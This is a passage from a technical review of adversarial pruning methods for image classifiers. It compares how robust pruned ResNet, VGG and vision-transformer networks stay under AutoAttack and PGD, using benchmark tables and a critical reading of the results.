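min over s of ( max over v of L̂(θ ⊙ M(s + v)) ), where ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ · ‖sₗ‖ in each layer l

Here L̂ is the loss on adversarial examples, v is a perturbation of the scores, and γ limits its size (it is unrelated to HARP's γ). The loss depends on the scores only through the mask, so v has an effect only where it moves a score across the cutoff. In effect, the inner maximisation looks for a nearby mask that is worse. Each training step works as follows:

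1. Run PGD against the pruned network to produce adversarial images.
2. Take one gradient step in v that raises the loss, and shrink vₗ in any layer where it exceeds the limit.
3. Compute the gradient at s + v and use it to update the scores.
4. Subtract v again.

The first five of the 20 passes through the data use the original method, and the other 15 add the perturbation. Pruning ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 took 3.96 hours instead of 3.27 when all 20 passes included the perturbation.

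*S2AP* tests this addition on HARP and HYDRA, using networks trained with TRADES. Zhao and Wressnegger co-wrote it, so its version of HARP is probably faithful to theirs. The table shows the robust accuracy (%) of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with standard deviations. The unpruned network's robust accuracy was 49.36%.

| Sparsity | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
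| 80% | 48.86 ± 0.16 | 50.10 ± 0.21 | 47.55 ± 0.81 | 48.30 ± 0.91 |
| 90% | 49.47 ± 0.24 | 50.34 ± 0.33 | 46.76 ± 1.34 | 47.27 ± 1.09 |
| 95% | 48.29 ± 0.44 | 49.50 ± 0.46 | 42.95 ± 1.38 | 44.21 ± 0.92 |
| 99% | 42.24 ± 0.13 | 42.98 ± 0.39 | 36.10 ± 1.41 | 37.24 ± 1.20 |

HARP gains between 0.7 and 1.2 points, more than the standard deviations. HYDRA's gains are similar in size but all lie within one standard deviation of its original results, so any one of them could be due to chance. S2AP did better in 43 of 48 comparisons across three networks, two datasets and four sparsities, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Still, the improvement is not quite as consistent as the paper claims. For WideResNet-28-4 on SVHN, the differences range from a gain of 11 points to a loss of 5, and the original methods' results fluctuate as sparsity rises.

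The table also qualifies the earlier claim about HARP. At 99% sparsity, HARP lost seven points of robust accuracy in the table, compared with four in Zhao and Wressnegger's own test of the same kind of network and training.

It is less clear that better masks produce the gain, because S2AP also changes the fine-tuning. It uses adversarial weight perturbation, which shifts the remaining weights in the direction that raises the loss and computes each update from there. This can itself make a network more robust. To separate the two effects, *S2AP* reports robust accuracy straight after pruning, before any fine-tuning. S2AP's masks were better in 39 of 48 comparisons, but often by very little. For HARP on ResNet18 at 90% sparsity, the new mask was ahead by 0.18 points before fine-tuning and 0.87 afterwards. At 95%, it was behind by 0.6 points before and ahead by 1.2 afterwards. Most of the improvement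 in these two cases therefore seems to come from the fine-tuning. Giving the original masks the same fine-tuning would show how much the new masks contribute.

In other cases, the new mask was much better at first, but ordinary fine-tuning removed nearly all of its advantage. For HARP on VGG16 at 99% sparsity, S2AP raised robust accuracy before fine-tuning from 24.2% to 36.4%. After fine-tuning, the two versions reached 41.4% and 42.0%.

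On ResNet18, perturbing the weights instead of the scores during the mask search produced less robust masks than the original HARP and HYDRA at all four sparsities. This supports perturbing the scores, but the reason for the difference is uncertain. *S2AP* suggests that more stable masks may play a part, and shows that they generally stay closer to the first mask of the search. Stability doesn't prove that a mask is good, though, because a mask can also stay close to its starting point when the search explores less.

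Another reason for caution about gains of this size is that the limit γ, which differs between networks and datasets, was chosen from six values by comparing robust accuracy. The original methods had no corresponding setting to tune.

### Vision transformers and larger images

*S2AP* also includes what its authors believe is the first adversarial pruning of a vision transformer, a small eight-layer model for CIFAR-10. They used HYDRA and pruned every linear layer except the one that produces the class scores. They didn't try HARP because its method for learning layer shares doesn't carry over directly to transformers. The table shows clean and robust accuracy in percent.

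| Sparsity | Clean, HYDRA | Clean, with S2AP | Robust, HYDRA | Robust, with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 63.9 | 64.5 | 26.5 | 27.9 |
| 40% | 63.9 | 64.1 | 25.3 | 26.3 |
| 50% | 63.0 | 63.9 | 24.7 | 25.9 |

S2AP adds 1.0 to 1.4 points. The robust accuracies are just over half of ResNet18's at 80% sparsity. Much of that gap probably comes from the transformer rather than from pruning, since its clean accuracy is only 64% even at 20% sparsity. The results show that learned scores can work on a transformer. However, the sparsities tested are low for adversarial pruning, so the results don't show that a transformer can lose 90% of its weights and stay robust.

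On ImageNet, S2AP raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet50 pruned with HARP from 24.1% to 25.6% at 90% sparsity and from 12.9% to 15.8% at 99%. With HYDRA, the gain at 90% was larger, from 20.1% to 24.2%. The absolute figures are doubtful because *S2AP* reports a robust accuracy of 36.8% for the unpruned network, which came from Zhao and Wressnegger, while they measured 28.8% under AutoAttack and 32.8% under ten-step PGD. The attacks in the two papers must have differed, so the ImageNet results are useful for comparing pruning with and without S2AP, but not for comparing S2AP with the earlier HARP results.

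## Can a network be pruned before or during robust training?

RADMM, HYDRA and HARP all start with a full, adversarially trained network, and that training is usually the slowest part of the work. If a good mask were available from the start, only the sparse network would need adversarial training. A compromise is to let the mask change during adversarial training.

### Robust lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019, searched for a trainable subnetwork as follows:

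1. Give the full network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove a share of the smallest weights.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the network reaches the target sparsity, then train the subnetwork alone.

The pruned network, called a winning ticket, reaches about the same accuracy as the full network. It also does better than the same structure trained from new random weights, so the starting weights matter as well as the mask.

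The final training of a robust ticket is adversarial, and usually the training during the search is too. Ye and colleagues argued in 2019 that the hypothesis fails in this setting. According to Piras and colleagues, Cosentino and colleagues (2019) were the first to use robust training in both stages, and later work confirmed that robust tickets exist. Wang, Liao and colleagues also found robust tickets. They attributed the disagreement with Ye and colleagues mostly to their own search method, which pruned in many rounds and ranked the weights across the whole network.

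This search takes longer than training the full network once. Li, Wang and colleagues shortened it in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training* (2020) by removing 80% of the weights in a single step, after training with a low learning rate. The resulting tickets learned unusually fast. With ordinary training, a VGG16 ticket reached 91.3% accuracy in 20 passes through the data, compared with 88.1% for a standard winning ticket, although the two were level after 100 passes. A ticket from a weakly robust network also worked as the starting point for training a strongly robust one. Li and colleagues report that this cut the total time, including the search, by up to 49% for a large CIFAR-10 network.

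Robust Bird, one of two methods in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, searches for a subnetwork, or ticket, without using adversarial examples. It trains the full network normally and records after each pass which weights would remain if the smallest were pruned. Once this mask has almost stopped changing for several passes, Robust Bird resets the remaining weights and starts adversarial training. On CIFAR-100 at 90% sparsity, tickets found through ordinary training reached 25.8% robust accuracy, compared with 25.3% for tickets found using PGD. The difference is small, but it suggests that the more computationally demanding PGD search is unnecessary.

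### Robust masks over random weights

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, did not train the weights. They used HYDRA's search for a mask, but applied it to fixed random weights instead of adversarially trained ones, so whatever the network learned was in the mask. In the version that worked best, all the weights in a layer had the same size and differed only in sign, so a rule that prunes the smallest weights could not have chosen between them.

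However, only the weights are untrained. On CIFAR-10, the mask was adversarially trained, with a seven-step PGD attack at every step of the search.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 ticket with 20% of the weights had a robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 only 2.1 points below that of the adversarially trained full network. Its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. Tickets with more than about 60% of the weights did much worse, which makes sense because a mask that keeps nearly all the weights leaves the network close to its random starting state.

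Larger random networks gave better tickets, probably because they offer more combinations to choose from. The table shows the ImageNet results, with accuracy in percent.

| Network | Weights kept (millions) | Clean / robust, 2/255 | Clean / robust, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarially trained | 11.2 | 56.3 / 37.1 | 50.4 / 25.5 |
| Ticket from ResNet50 | 9.4 | 53.8 / 35.2 | 46.4 / 22.0 |
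| Ticket from ResNet101 | 10.6 | 60.6 / 40.7 | 54.8 / 26.7 |

The ResNet101 ticket beats a trained network of about the same size, but the ticket has many more layers, and finding it required searching over all of the roughly 42 million weights in the full ResNet101. The comparison therefore doesn't show that random weights are as good as trained ones in the same architecture.

In other experiments by Fu and colleagues, masks over adversarially trained weights were consistently more robust than masks over random weights at the same sparsity. Masks over ordinarily trained weights were the least robust of the three. They think this is because ordinary training makes a network's internal features more sensitive to noise, and they measured larger changes in those features when they added random noise to the images.

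Removing rows or kernels within filters produced tickets, though less robust ones, but removing whole channels did not. A practical advantage is that several tasks can share one random network, with only a mask stored for each task. A mask needs one bit per weight, about 3% of the space of a 32-bit weight.

### Switching at random between tickets

Fu and colleagues noticed that adversarial examples for one ticket often failed on another from the same random network. They used this in a defence called R2S, which picks one of six tickets at random for each prediction. The tickets keep between 5% and 30% of the weights. The attacker knows all six but not which one will process the image.

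The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The two adaptive attacks are versions of 20-step PGD that use all six tickets. One averages the tickets' gradients, and the other attacks their averaged prediction.

| Test | ResNet18, adversarially trained | R2S on ResNet18 | WideResNet32, adversarially trained | R2S on WideResNet32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.7 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 81.9 |
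| PGD, 20 steps | 50.2 | 63.9 | 52.3 | 67.6 |
| Averaged gradients | – | 57.6 | – | 65.0 |
| Averaged prediction | – | 59.1 | – | 62.1 |
| AutoAttack | 46.4 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 56.1 |

R2S gains about 14 points under PGD on ResNet18 but only 5.5 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack also does more damage than either adaptive attack, although those were designed for this defence. This may be partly luck, since AutoAttack combines four attacks and so gets several tries against a network that changes at random. But the adaptive attacks were also short. Stochastic Activation Pruning, which also relied on randomness, resisted attacks with averaged gradients until Dhillon and Carlini found a better way to compute the gradients. R2S would need to be tested against a longer attack that looks for input changes that fool all six tickets before its gain could be considered established.

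### Removing and regrowing weights

A mask chosen before training can't correct its mistakes. Methods that prune during training can, because removed weights may return.

Flying Bird, the second method in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, starts with a random mask and runs adversarial training with ten-step PGD. Every 2,000 training steps, it does the following:

1. It removes a share k of the remaining weights, choosing the smallest.
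2. It restores an equal number of missing weights, choosing those with the largest gradients.
3. It sets the restored weights to zero and continues training.

Suppose a network keeps the weights A = 0.9, B = −0.5 and C = 0.1, while D and E are missing. The loss gradient is 0.2 for D and −0.8 for E. Flying Bird removes C and restores E, because changing E would lower the loss faster than changing D. E starts at zero, so restoring it doesn't affect the network's output. With a learning rate of 0.1, the next step raises it to 0.08.

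The share k starts at 50% and shrinks gradually, so the mask changes a lot at first and hardly at all by the end. The paper's settings for CIFAR-10 allow about 35 such updates over the 200 passes through the data.

A variant called Flying Bird+ also lets the sparsity change. It removes more weights than it restores if the gap between robust accuracy on training and validation images keeps growing, and restores more than it removes if the validation loss stops improving. The stated sparsity is only the starting value. A Flying Bird+ network that starts at 80% ends up using half as much computation per image as a Flying Bird network at 80%, so it is much sparser by the end of training.

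### Does sparsity prevent robust overfitting?

During adversarial training, robust accuracy on new images often peaks and then falls while it keeps rising on the training images, which is called robust overfitting. In *Sparsity Winning Twice*, the robust accuracy of an unpruned ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 fell from a peak of 51.1% to 43.6% at the end of training, while its clean accuracy rose by two points.

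The table compares it with sparse networks under 20-step PGD at 8/255. "Best" is the version with the highest robust accuracy on a separate validation set. The gap is the difference in robust accuracy between training and test images, in percentage points. The last column gives the arithmetic operations used in training as a share of the full network's. "Small dense" is an unpruned network with as many weights as the sparse ones.

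| Network | Best (%) | Final (%) | Gap | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 51.1 | 43.6 | 38.8 | 100% |
| Small dense, as 80% sparsity | 49.0 | 44.2 | 21.7 | 9% |
| Robust Bird, 80% | 50.2 | 46.1 | 23.4 | 27% |
| Flying Bird, 80% | 51.6 | 46.4 | 28.9 | 31% |
| Flying Bird+, 80% at start | 51.7 | 47.5 | 23.9 | 16% |
| Small dense, as 90% sparsity | 46.8 | 45.5 | 13.9 | 3% |
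| Robust Bird, 90% | 49.1 | 46.6 | 16.6 | 17% |
| Flying Bird, 90% | 51.0 | 48.1 | 20.1 | 18% |
| Flying Bird+, 90% at start | 50.9 | 49.3 | 15.2 | 9% |

At 90% sparsity, the final Flying Bird+ network is 5.7 points more robust than the final full network. Its gap between robust accuracy on training and test images is also nearly 24 points smaller. If that gap was measured at the end of training, robust accuracy on the training images was about 82% for the full network and about 64% for Flying Bird+, so most of the reduction comes from fitting the training images less closely.

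Early stopping, which keeps the best version of the network instead of the last, removes most of the sparse networks' advantage. The best full network is 0.6 points behind the best Flying Bird+ network. Under AutoAttack, it is slightly ahead of Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity, with 47.4% against 47.1%, although Flying Bird+ still leads by 2.5 points when the final versions are compared. Sparsity thus protects against training for too long, but adds little if training already stops at the right time. The more useful result is that the sparse networks match the full one.

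The protection also depends on how much capacity remains. In the much larger WideResNet-34-10, robust accuracy fell from its peak by 7.9 points without pruning and by 8.5 points with Flying Bird+ at 80% sparsity. Flying Bird+ didn't reduce the fall in ResNet18 at 40% sparsity either.

Having fewer weights doesn't fully explain the sparse networks' results, because small dense networks also overfit less but reach a lower peak robust accuracy. The position of the weights matters too, though the mask doesn't seem to need much learning. One comparison method set each layer's sparsity by a formula and chose the weights within the layer at random. At 80% sparsity, its best robust accuracy was 51.1%, almost a percentage point higher than Robust Bird's. As with HARP, a good division of weights between layers may account for much of the benefit.

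### Other ways to learn the mask and weights together

TwinRep replaces each weight matrix with two matrices of the same size and multiplies them entry by entry:

θ = W₁ ⊙ W₂

TwinRep stores each weight as the product of two factors. Adversarial training adjusts both factors, and TwinRep removes the weights whose products are closest to zero. Piras and colleagues liken the effect to weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Suppose the loss gradient for a weight is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. An ordinary weight falls by 0.1, whatever its size. If the weight is 0.09, stored as 0.3 × 0.3, each factor has a gradient of 0.3 and falls to 0.27, so the product falls by only 0.017. A weight of 0.81, stored as 0.9 × 0.9, falls by 0.154. Small weights therefore tend to stay small and large ones adapt quickly, which should make the final removal less harmful. Multiplying the matrices after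 training gives back a single set of weights.

Bayesian connectivity sampling, by Özdenizci and Legenstein (2021), treats the choice of connections as a matter of probability. It begins with a prior, which gives sparse networks a higher probability before any training. Combining this with the adversarial loss gives a posterior, a distribution that favours networks that are both sparse and robust. The quantity to minimise is

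adversarial loss − log p(θ)

where p(θ) is the prior probability of the weights. The method then samples its connections from the posterior, whereas Flying Bird always removes the smallest weights and restores those with the largest gradients. Sampling again during training lets removed connections return within a fixed budget.

ATMC, from Gui, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness*, combines pruning with two other kinds of compression. It writes each layer's weight matrix as

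W = UV + C

and minimises the adversarial loss under two limits. The matrices U, V and C may together have at most k non-zero entries across the whole network. Each matrix may also use at most 2ᵇ different non-zero values, which makes the entries cheaper to store. Limiting the values in this way is quantization, and splitting a matrix into a product is factorisation.

ATMC represents a weight matrix as UV + C, and the product UV can reduce the number of nonzero entries needed. For example, pruning alone can't remove any of the 16 entries in a 4 × 4 matrix of ones without changing the matrix, but multiplying a column of four ones by a row of four ones reproduces it with eight entries. If one entry of the matrix differs from the rest, C can correct it with one more nonzero entry. ATMC can also set UV to zero and prune C directly, so ordinary pruning is a special case.

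Meeting both limits at once is difficult, so ATMC uses ADMM, as RADMM does, and keeps two copies of the weights. The first goes through adversarial training and keeps only its k largest entries after each step. The second groups its entries into clusters, one of which is fixed at zero, and replaces each entry with its cluster's average. Because k and b apply to the whole network, a developer can keep more weights in the same storage by allowing fewer possible values, or the reverse.

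Gui and colleagues report that their method balances size, accuracy and robustness better than the alternatives. They built most of those alternatives themselves by combining standard compression steps with adversarial training, because no existing method had the same goal. They aimed only to make the model smaller, and they note that making it faster would need a different sparsity limit.

### Does it save training time?

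By the figures in *Sparsity Winning Twice*, training ResNet18 adversarially, removing the smallest 80% of its weights and training the rest again takes 125% of the operations needed to train the full network alone. Robust Bird takes 27%, including about two percentage points for its search. Flying Bird, which has no separate search, takes 31%.

These are counts of operations, and ordinary hardware gains little speed from scattered zeros, so the saving in training time would be much smaller. The 49% that Li and colleagues report is based on measured time, but it comes from a ticket that needs fewer passes through the data.

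Other methods save less computation. A search for Robust Scratch Tickets still computes adversarial examples and updates a score for every weight in the full network. TwinRep trains two numbers for each weight. If a robust full network is available to download, pruning it may require the least computation, since the adversarial training has already been done.

It is harder to say which approach gives the more robust network for the same effort, partly because HYDRA trained its CIFAR-10 networks on about 500,000 additional images that *Sparsity Winning Twice* did not use.

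### Updating few weights without removing any

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) also uses a sparse mask. Its method, SAFT, starts with a network that has had only ordinary training and makes it robust by changing about 5% of its weights. The other weights keep their values and are still used in every prediction, so SAFT does not prune the network or make it smaller.

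The difference lies in what the mask multiplies. Pruning uses θ ⊙ m, which sets weights to zero. SAFT applies the mask to the gradient:

θ ← θ − η · (m ⊙ ∇L)

where η is the learning rate and L the adversarial loss. To choose the mask, SAFT runs one pass of adversarial training, averages the absolute gradient of each weight, and selects the weights with the largest averages.

On CIFAR-10, the vision transformer ViT-B reached 41.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with SAFT and 41.2% when adversarial training updated every weight. Its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower with SAFT. Two other transformers lost two to three points of robust accuracy with SAFT compared with full training.

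One of their experiments bears on pruning. In a fully trained robust ViT-B, they set the 5% of weights with the largest accumulated gradients to zero, without retraining. Robust accuracy fell from 43.6% to 3.7%, but only to 39.5% when they removed a random 5% instead. Clean accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 29.8%, so these weights matter for more than robustness. Before adversarial training, the top 5% of weights by gradient and the top 5% by size overlapped by only 5.3%, about what chance would produce. A pruning rule based on size alone could therefore remove weights that adversarial training relies on, although the experiment doesn't show which weights are safe to delete.

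SAFT saves memory but almost no time. Training ViT-B took 4.84 hours, compared with 4.86 for full adversarial training, because SAFT still computes every gradient before discarding most of them. Peak memory fell from 6.55 to 5.58 GiB.

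## How robust are pruned networks when all are tested in the same way?

The papers that introduced the adversarial pruning methods used different networks, training data, sparsities and attacks, so their figures can't show which method works best. Piras and colleagues therefore added a benchmark to their survey. They pruned the same two kinds of network with every implementation they could get to work, then attacked all the pruned networks in the same way.

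### What the original papers had tested

The survey's journal version, Piras et al. (2025), finds an AutoAttack test for only nine of the 26 methods. The other 17 were tested mainly with PGD, in a few cases because AutoAttack didn't exist yet. Three of these were tested with fewer than ten PGD steps, although ten is a bare minimum. Even the papers that included AutoAttack often used it on only a few selected networks and PGD on the rest.

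AutoAttack suits pruned networks. Croce and colleagues accept a network on RobustBench only if its gradients are generally not zero, its predictions involve no randomness, and it runs no optimisation while making a prediction. They argue that a standard attack can then measure robustness fairly accurately in most cases, without a new attack for each defence. A network with a fixed mask normally meets all three conditions, but Stochastic Activation Pruning and R2S fail the second because they choose at random which parts of the network to use.

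### The set-up

Piras et al. pruned ResNet18 and VGG16 networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They ran AutoAttack on the whole test set with a budget of 8/255. They tested methods that remove single weights at sparsities of 90%, 95% and 99%. They tested methods that remove whole filters, which do more damage at the same sparsity, at 50%, 75% and 90%.

Piras et al. count 11 available implementations but report results for ten methods. All ten can remove single weights and four can also remove filters, so there are 14 networks for each combination of dataset, architecture and sparsity level, or 168 in total. Fourteen of the 168 have no result, all on SVHN, where some of the code failed to train a usable network. Piras et al. wrote the SVHN code for five methods that had none, and therefore draw their conclusions mainly from CIFAR-10. They also trained HYDRA without the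 additional images that its developers used.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows clean and robust accuracy in percent for eight of the methods on ResNet18, with single weights removed.

| Method | Full network | 90% sparsity | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.38 / 45.40 | 83.38 / 45.69 | 83.11 / 45.50 |
| HYDRA | 79.28 / 46.92 | 76.74 / 43.34 | 76.16 / 42.45 | 72.21 / 38.80 |
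| RADMM | 79.06 / 44.42 | 80.54 / 43.68 | 79.33 / 42.56 | 71.17 / 37.21 |
| PwoA | 81.30 / 49.48 | 83.29 / 45.35 | 82.58 / 41.25 | 76.33 / 28.95 |
| MAD | 80.27 / 43.50 | 73.67 / 41.10 | 70.70 / 38.96 | 58.90 / 29.26 |
| Flying Bird | – | 80.69 / 46.49 | 77.42 / 46.10 | 75.40 / 42.02 |
| Robust Bird | – | 78.16 / 43.35 | 79.27 / 44.60 | 69.36 / 37.08 |
| TwinRep | – | 76.37 / 42.93 | 73.19 / 41.47 | 64.97 / 36.10 |

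HARP's clean accuracy rises by two points at 90% sparsity, while its robust accuracy falls by four. Out of every 100 test images, AutoAttack turns about 32 of the full network's correct predictions into errors, compared with about 38 for the pruned network. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would conclude that pruning had improved the network. HARP loses almost no further accuracy on either measure when sparsity increases from 90% to 99%.

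PwoA, which prunes without adversarial examples, started from the same full network as HARP, so these two are the easiest to compare. They are level at 90% sparsity. At 99%, PwoA still classifies 76% of unaltered images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 16.5 points below HARP's. On VGG16, PwoA's robust accuracy already falls from 45.1% to 30.5% at 90% sparsity. PwoA's approach of imitating a robust teacher on unaltered images therefore seems to work only while the pruned network has plenty of weights left.

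The other methods started from networks of differing quality, which makes the ranking harder to interpret. At 90% sparsity, RADMM lost only 0.7 points, the least of the five methods with a full network for comparison. It still finished less than two points behind HARP, because its full network was five points weaker. Some of HARP's lead at this sparsity therefore comes from the original training. At 99%, HARP finished ahead and also lost less, dropping four points while RADMM lost seven and HYDRA eight.

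Flying Bird, Robust Bird and TwinRep don't prune a fully trained network, so the table has no starting network for them and only their final robustness can be compared. Flying Bird has the highest final robustness at 90% and 95% sparsity. Flying Bird and HARP are the only methods that stay above 40% robustness at 99% sparsity, on both ResNet18 and VGG16.

The SVHN results are more erratic. Flying Bird's robust accuracy on ResNet18 rises from 39.8% at 90% sparsity to 47.4% at 95%, then falls to 41.8% at 99%. There is no obvious reason why removing half of the remaining weights would add more than seven points, so much of this is probably variation between training runs. HARP's robust accuracy on ResNet18 drops from 46.0% at 95% sparsity to 34.4% at 99%, although its clean accuracy rises slightly. On VGG16, Flying Bird's robust accuracy stays between 48.8% and 49.9%, higher than that of any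 of the unpruned VGG16 networks that the other methods started from.

### How much PGD had overestimated robustness

Piras et al. found published PGD results on CIFAR-10 for four methods that they could compare with their own AutoAttack results. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for networks with individual weights removed.

| Method and network | Published, PGD | Retest, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
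| RADMM, ResNet18 | 47.0 (93.75% sparsity) | 43.7 (90%) |
| Robust Bird, ResNet18 | 49.1 (90%) | 43.4 (90%) |
| TwinRep, ResNet18 | 49.3 (90%) | 42.9 (90%) |
| Flying Bird, ResNet18 | 51.0 (90%) | 46.5 (90%) |
| RADMM, VGG16 | 45.0 (93.75%) | 39.9 (90%) |
| Robust Bird, VGG16 | 47.1 (90%) | 41.6 (90%) |
| Flying Bird, VGG16 | 48.5 (90%) | 44.0 (90%) |

When the filter-pruned networks are included, the published figures were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than the retested ones. RADMM's retested networks scored lower than the originals even though they kept more weights, which should have helped them.

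Piras et al. changed the attack, but they also trained and pruned the networks again. *Sparsity Winning Twice* ran both attacks on the same networks, which helps show how much the retraining and repruning matter. Its Flying Bird+ network scored 4.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, about the same gap as Flying Bird's in the table, which suggests that the stronger attack explains most of the difference. But the gap varies too much between methods to correct old PGD results by subtracting a fixed amount.

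### Removing whole filters

Four methods can be compared at 90% sparsity in both forms. The table shows their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Method | ResNet18, single weights | ResNet18, filters | VGG16, single weights | VGG16, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 43.68 | 37.30 | 39.92 | 31.79 |
| HARP | 45.40 | 41.59 | 42.83 | 35.62 |
| PwoA | 45.35 | 28.56 | 30.49 | 18.39 |
| TwinRep | 42.93 | 44.30 | 41.84 | 42.14 |

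For RADMM, removing 90% of the weights as whole filters harms robustness about as much as removing 99% of them individually, which left 37.2% on ResNet18 and 31.3% on VGG16. Removing whole filters makes the network run faster on ordinary hardware, but the loss of robustness is substantial.

TwinRep is the exception, as its filter-pruned networks are slightly more robust than those with single weights removed, by 1.4 points on ResNet18 and 0.3 on VGG16. On ResNet18 their clean accuracy is also two points higher. These small gains don't show that removing filters helps, and on SVHN the filter-pruned networks are less robust, as usual. The more useful finding is that TwinRep loses little robustness as more filters are removed. On ResNet18, its robust accuracy is 45.6% at 50% sparsity and 44.3% at 90%.

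*S2AP* also tests HARP and HYDRA with whole channels removed, but measures the reduction in arithmetic operations instead of weights. With a quarter of the operations left, HARP and HYDRA were almost equally robust on ResNet18, at 49.6% and 49.3%. With a fifteenth left, HARP's robustness was 48.3% and HYDRA's was 38.7%. HYDRA prunes every layer equally, whereas HARP can spare the layers that matter most, and this difference seems to become important once few channels remain.

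### Why the division between layers matters

HARP and Flying Bird, the two strongest methods on CIFAR-10, both adjust how much they remove from each layer. Piras et al. suspect that this is why the two methods do best. The ranking alone can't confirm it, because the methods differ in many other ways. For example, Flying Bird changes its mask throughout training, and HARP started from a better network than most.

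A simpler experiment isolates the effect. Piras et al. took the plain rule of removing the smallest weights and changed only the share removed from each layer, using LAMP to set the shares. LAMP sorts a layer's weights by size and gives each one a score:

score of wᵢ = wᵢ² / (sum of the squares of wᵢ and all larger weights in the layer)

It then keeps the highest scores in the whole network. Within a layer, this still removes the smallest weights first. The difference lies in how it compares weights from different layers, because each score depends on what else the layer has to offer. The two four-weight layers from the earlier example, where a single global threshold emptied layer B, get these scores:

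| Layer | Weights | LAMP scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1, 0.44, 0.25, 0.16 |
| B | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1, 0.26, 0.11, 0.03 |

Keeping the four highest scores leaves two weights in each layer. The largest weight in a layer always scores 1, so LAMP can't remove a whole layer unless it keeps fewer weights than the network has layers. A layer dominated by a few large weights loses more of its other weights, because their scores are low. Calculating the scores requires no training and takes almost no time.

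The table shows the effect on robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Network and sparsity | Smallest weights | With LAMP | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 90% | 39.69 | 42.19 | 2.50 |
| ResNet18, 95% | 37.57 | 39.94 | 2.37 |
| ResNet18, 99% | 30.04 | 36.98 | 6.94 |
| VGG16, 90% | 35.54 | 40.12 | 4.58 |
| VGG16, 95% | 32.47 | 37.81 | 5.34 |
| VGG16, 99% | 27.52 | 33.07 | 5.55 |

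LAMP adds between 2.4 and 6.9 points. On ResNet18 at 99% sparsity, the simple rule with LAMP beats five of the ten methods in the benchmark, including TwinRep, MAD and PwoA. It comes within a quarter of a point of RADMM and Robust Bird. On VGG16, it beats five methods at 90% and 99% sparsity, but only two at 95%.

Few papers in the survey compared their criterion with such a simple one. The results suggest that some papers credited elaborate weight scoring with a benefit that a better division of sparsity between layers would have provided on its own. Some elaborate methods still have an advantage at 99% sparsity on ResNet18, where HARP is 8.5 points ahead of the simple rule with LAMP and Flying Bird is five points ahead.

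### Robustness at other budgets

Robust accuracy at 8/255 does not measure how a network handles smaller or larger changes. A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every budget. Drawing this curve with PGD or AutoAttack requires a separate run for each point, but a minimum-norm attack needs only one run because it looks for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify each image. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is then the share of images for which the attack needed a change larger than ε.

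Suppose the attack finds these smallest changes for five images, in units of 1/255, where 0 means that the network is wrong without any change:

- Network A: 0, 3, 6, 10 and 14
- Network B: 5, 6, 7, 7 and 9

| Budget | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 60% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 40% | 20% |
| 12/255 | 20% | 0% |

Network B is more robust to small changes than network A, but less robust to large ones. Someone who tested only at 8/255 would choose A without learning that B handles small changes perfectly.

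Piras et al. drew such curves for HARP, HYDRA and Flying Bird on CIFAR-10, using a minimum-norm attack called HO-FMN. HO-FMN uses 2,048 images to search for the attack settings that work best against each network, then attacks the remaining images with those settings. HARP was the most robust at small budgets. Flying Bird usually led only in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA was consistently the best at larger budgets.

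HARP's lead at small budgets is unsurprising, because robust accuracy at a budget of zero is the same as clean accuracy, and HARP has the highest clean accuracy of the three. HYDRA has the lowest but leads at large budgets, so its robust accuracy must fall more slowly as the budget grows. Flying Bird's first place in the AutoAttack results therefore depends partly on the choice of 8/255 as the budget for CIFAR-10. Someone worried about larger changes might prefer HYDRA, even though it looks mediocre at 8/255.

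Using a second attack is also a useful check. *AttackBench* (Cinà et al., 2025) recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones to avoid overly optimistic results. Like any attack, though, HO-FMN gives only an upper bound on robustness.

### Larger images

Pruning reduces accuracy more on ImageNet, which has much larger images and 1,000 classes. *S2AP* gives these clean and robust accuracies, in percent, for a ResNet50 pruned with the original versions of HARP and HYDRA.

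| Sparsity | HARP | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 / 36.8 | 60.3 / 36.8 |
| 80% | 61.5 / 33.0 | 51.4 / 29.7 |
| 90% | 54.9 / 24.1 | 48.1 / 20.1 |
| 95% | 40.7 / 21.1 | 33.3 / 16.4 |
| 99% | 28.7 / 12.9 | 26.1 / 11.4 |

On ImageNet, HARP at 80% sparsity behaves as it does on CIFAR-10, with slightly higher clean accuracy and lower robustness. At higher sparsity, both fall quickly. At 99%, HARP has lost more than half of its clean accuracy, whereas on CIFAR-10 it lost none. Part of the reason may be that training on ImageNet was shorter, with ten passes through the data to find the mask and 25 for fine-tuning, compared with 20 and 100 on CIFAR-10. ImageNet is also a harder task, so the network probably needs more of its weights.

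The full network's 36.8% is doubtful, since Zhao and Wressnegger, who supplied the network, measured only 28.8% under AutoAttack. Even the best ResNet-50 in the ImageNet list of RobustBench, maintained by Croce and colleagues, has 35.0% at 4/255. The fall between the table's first two rows may therefore be exaggerated, but the decline from 80% to 99% sparsity doesn't depend on the 36.8% figure.

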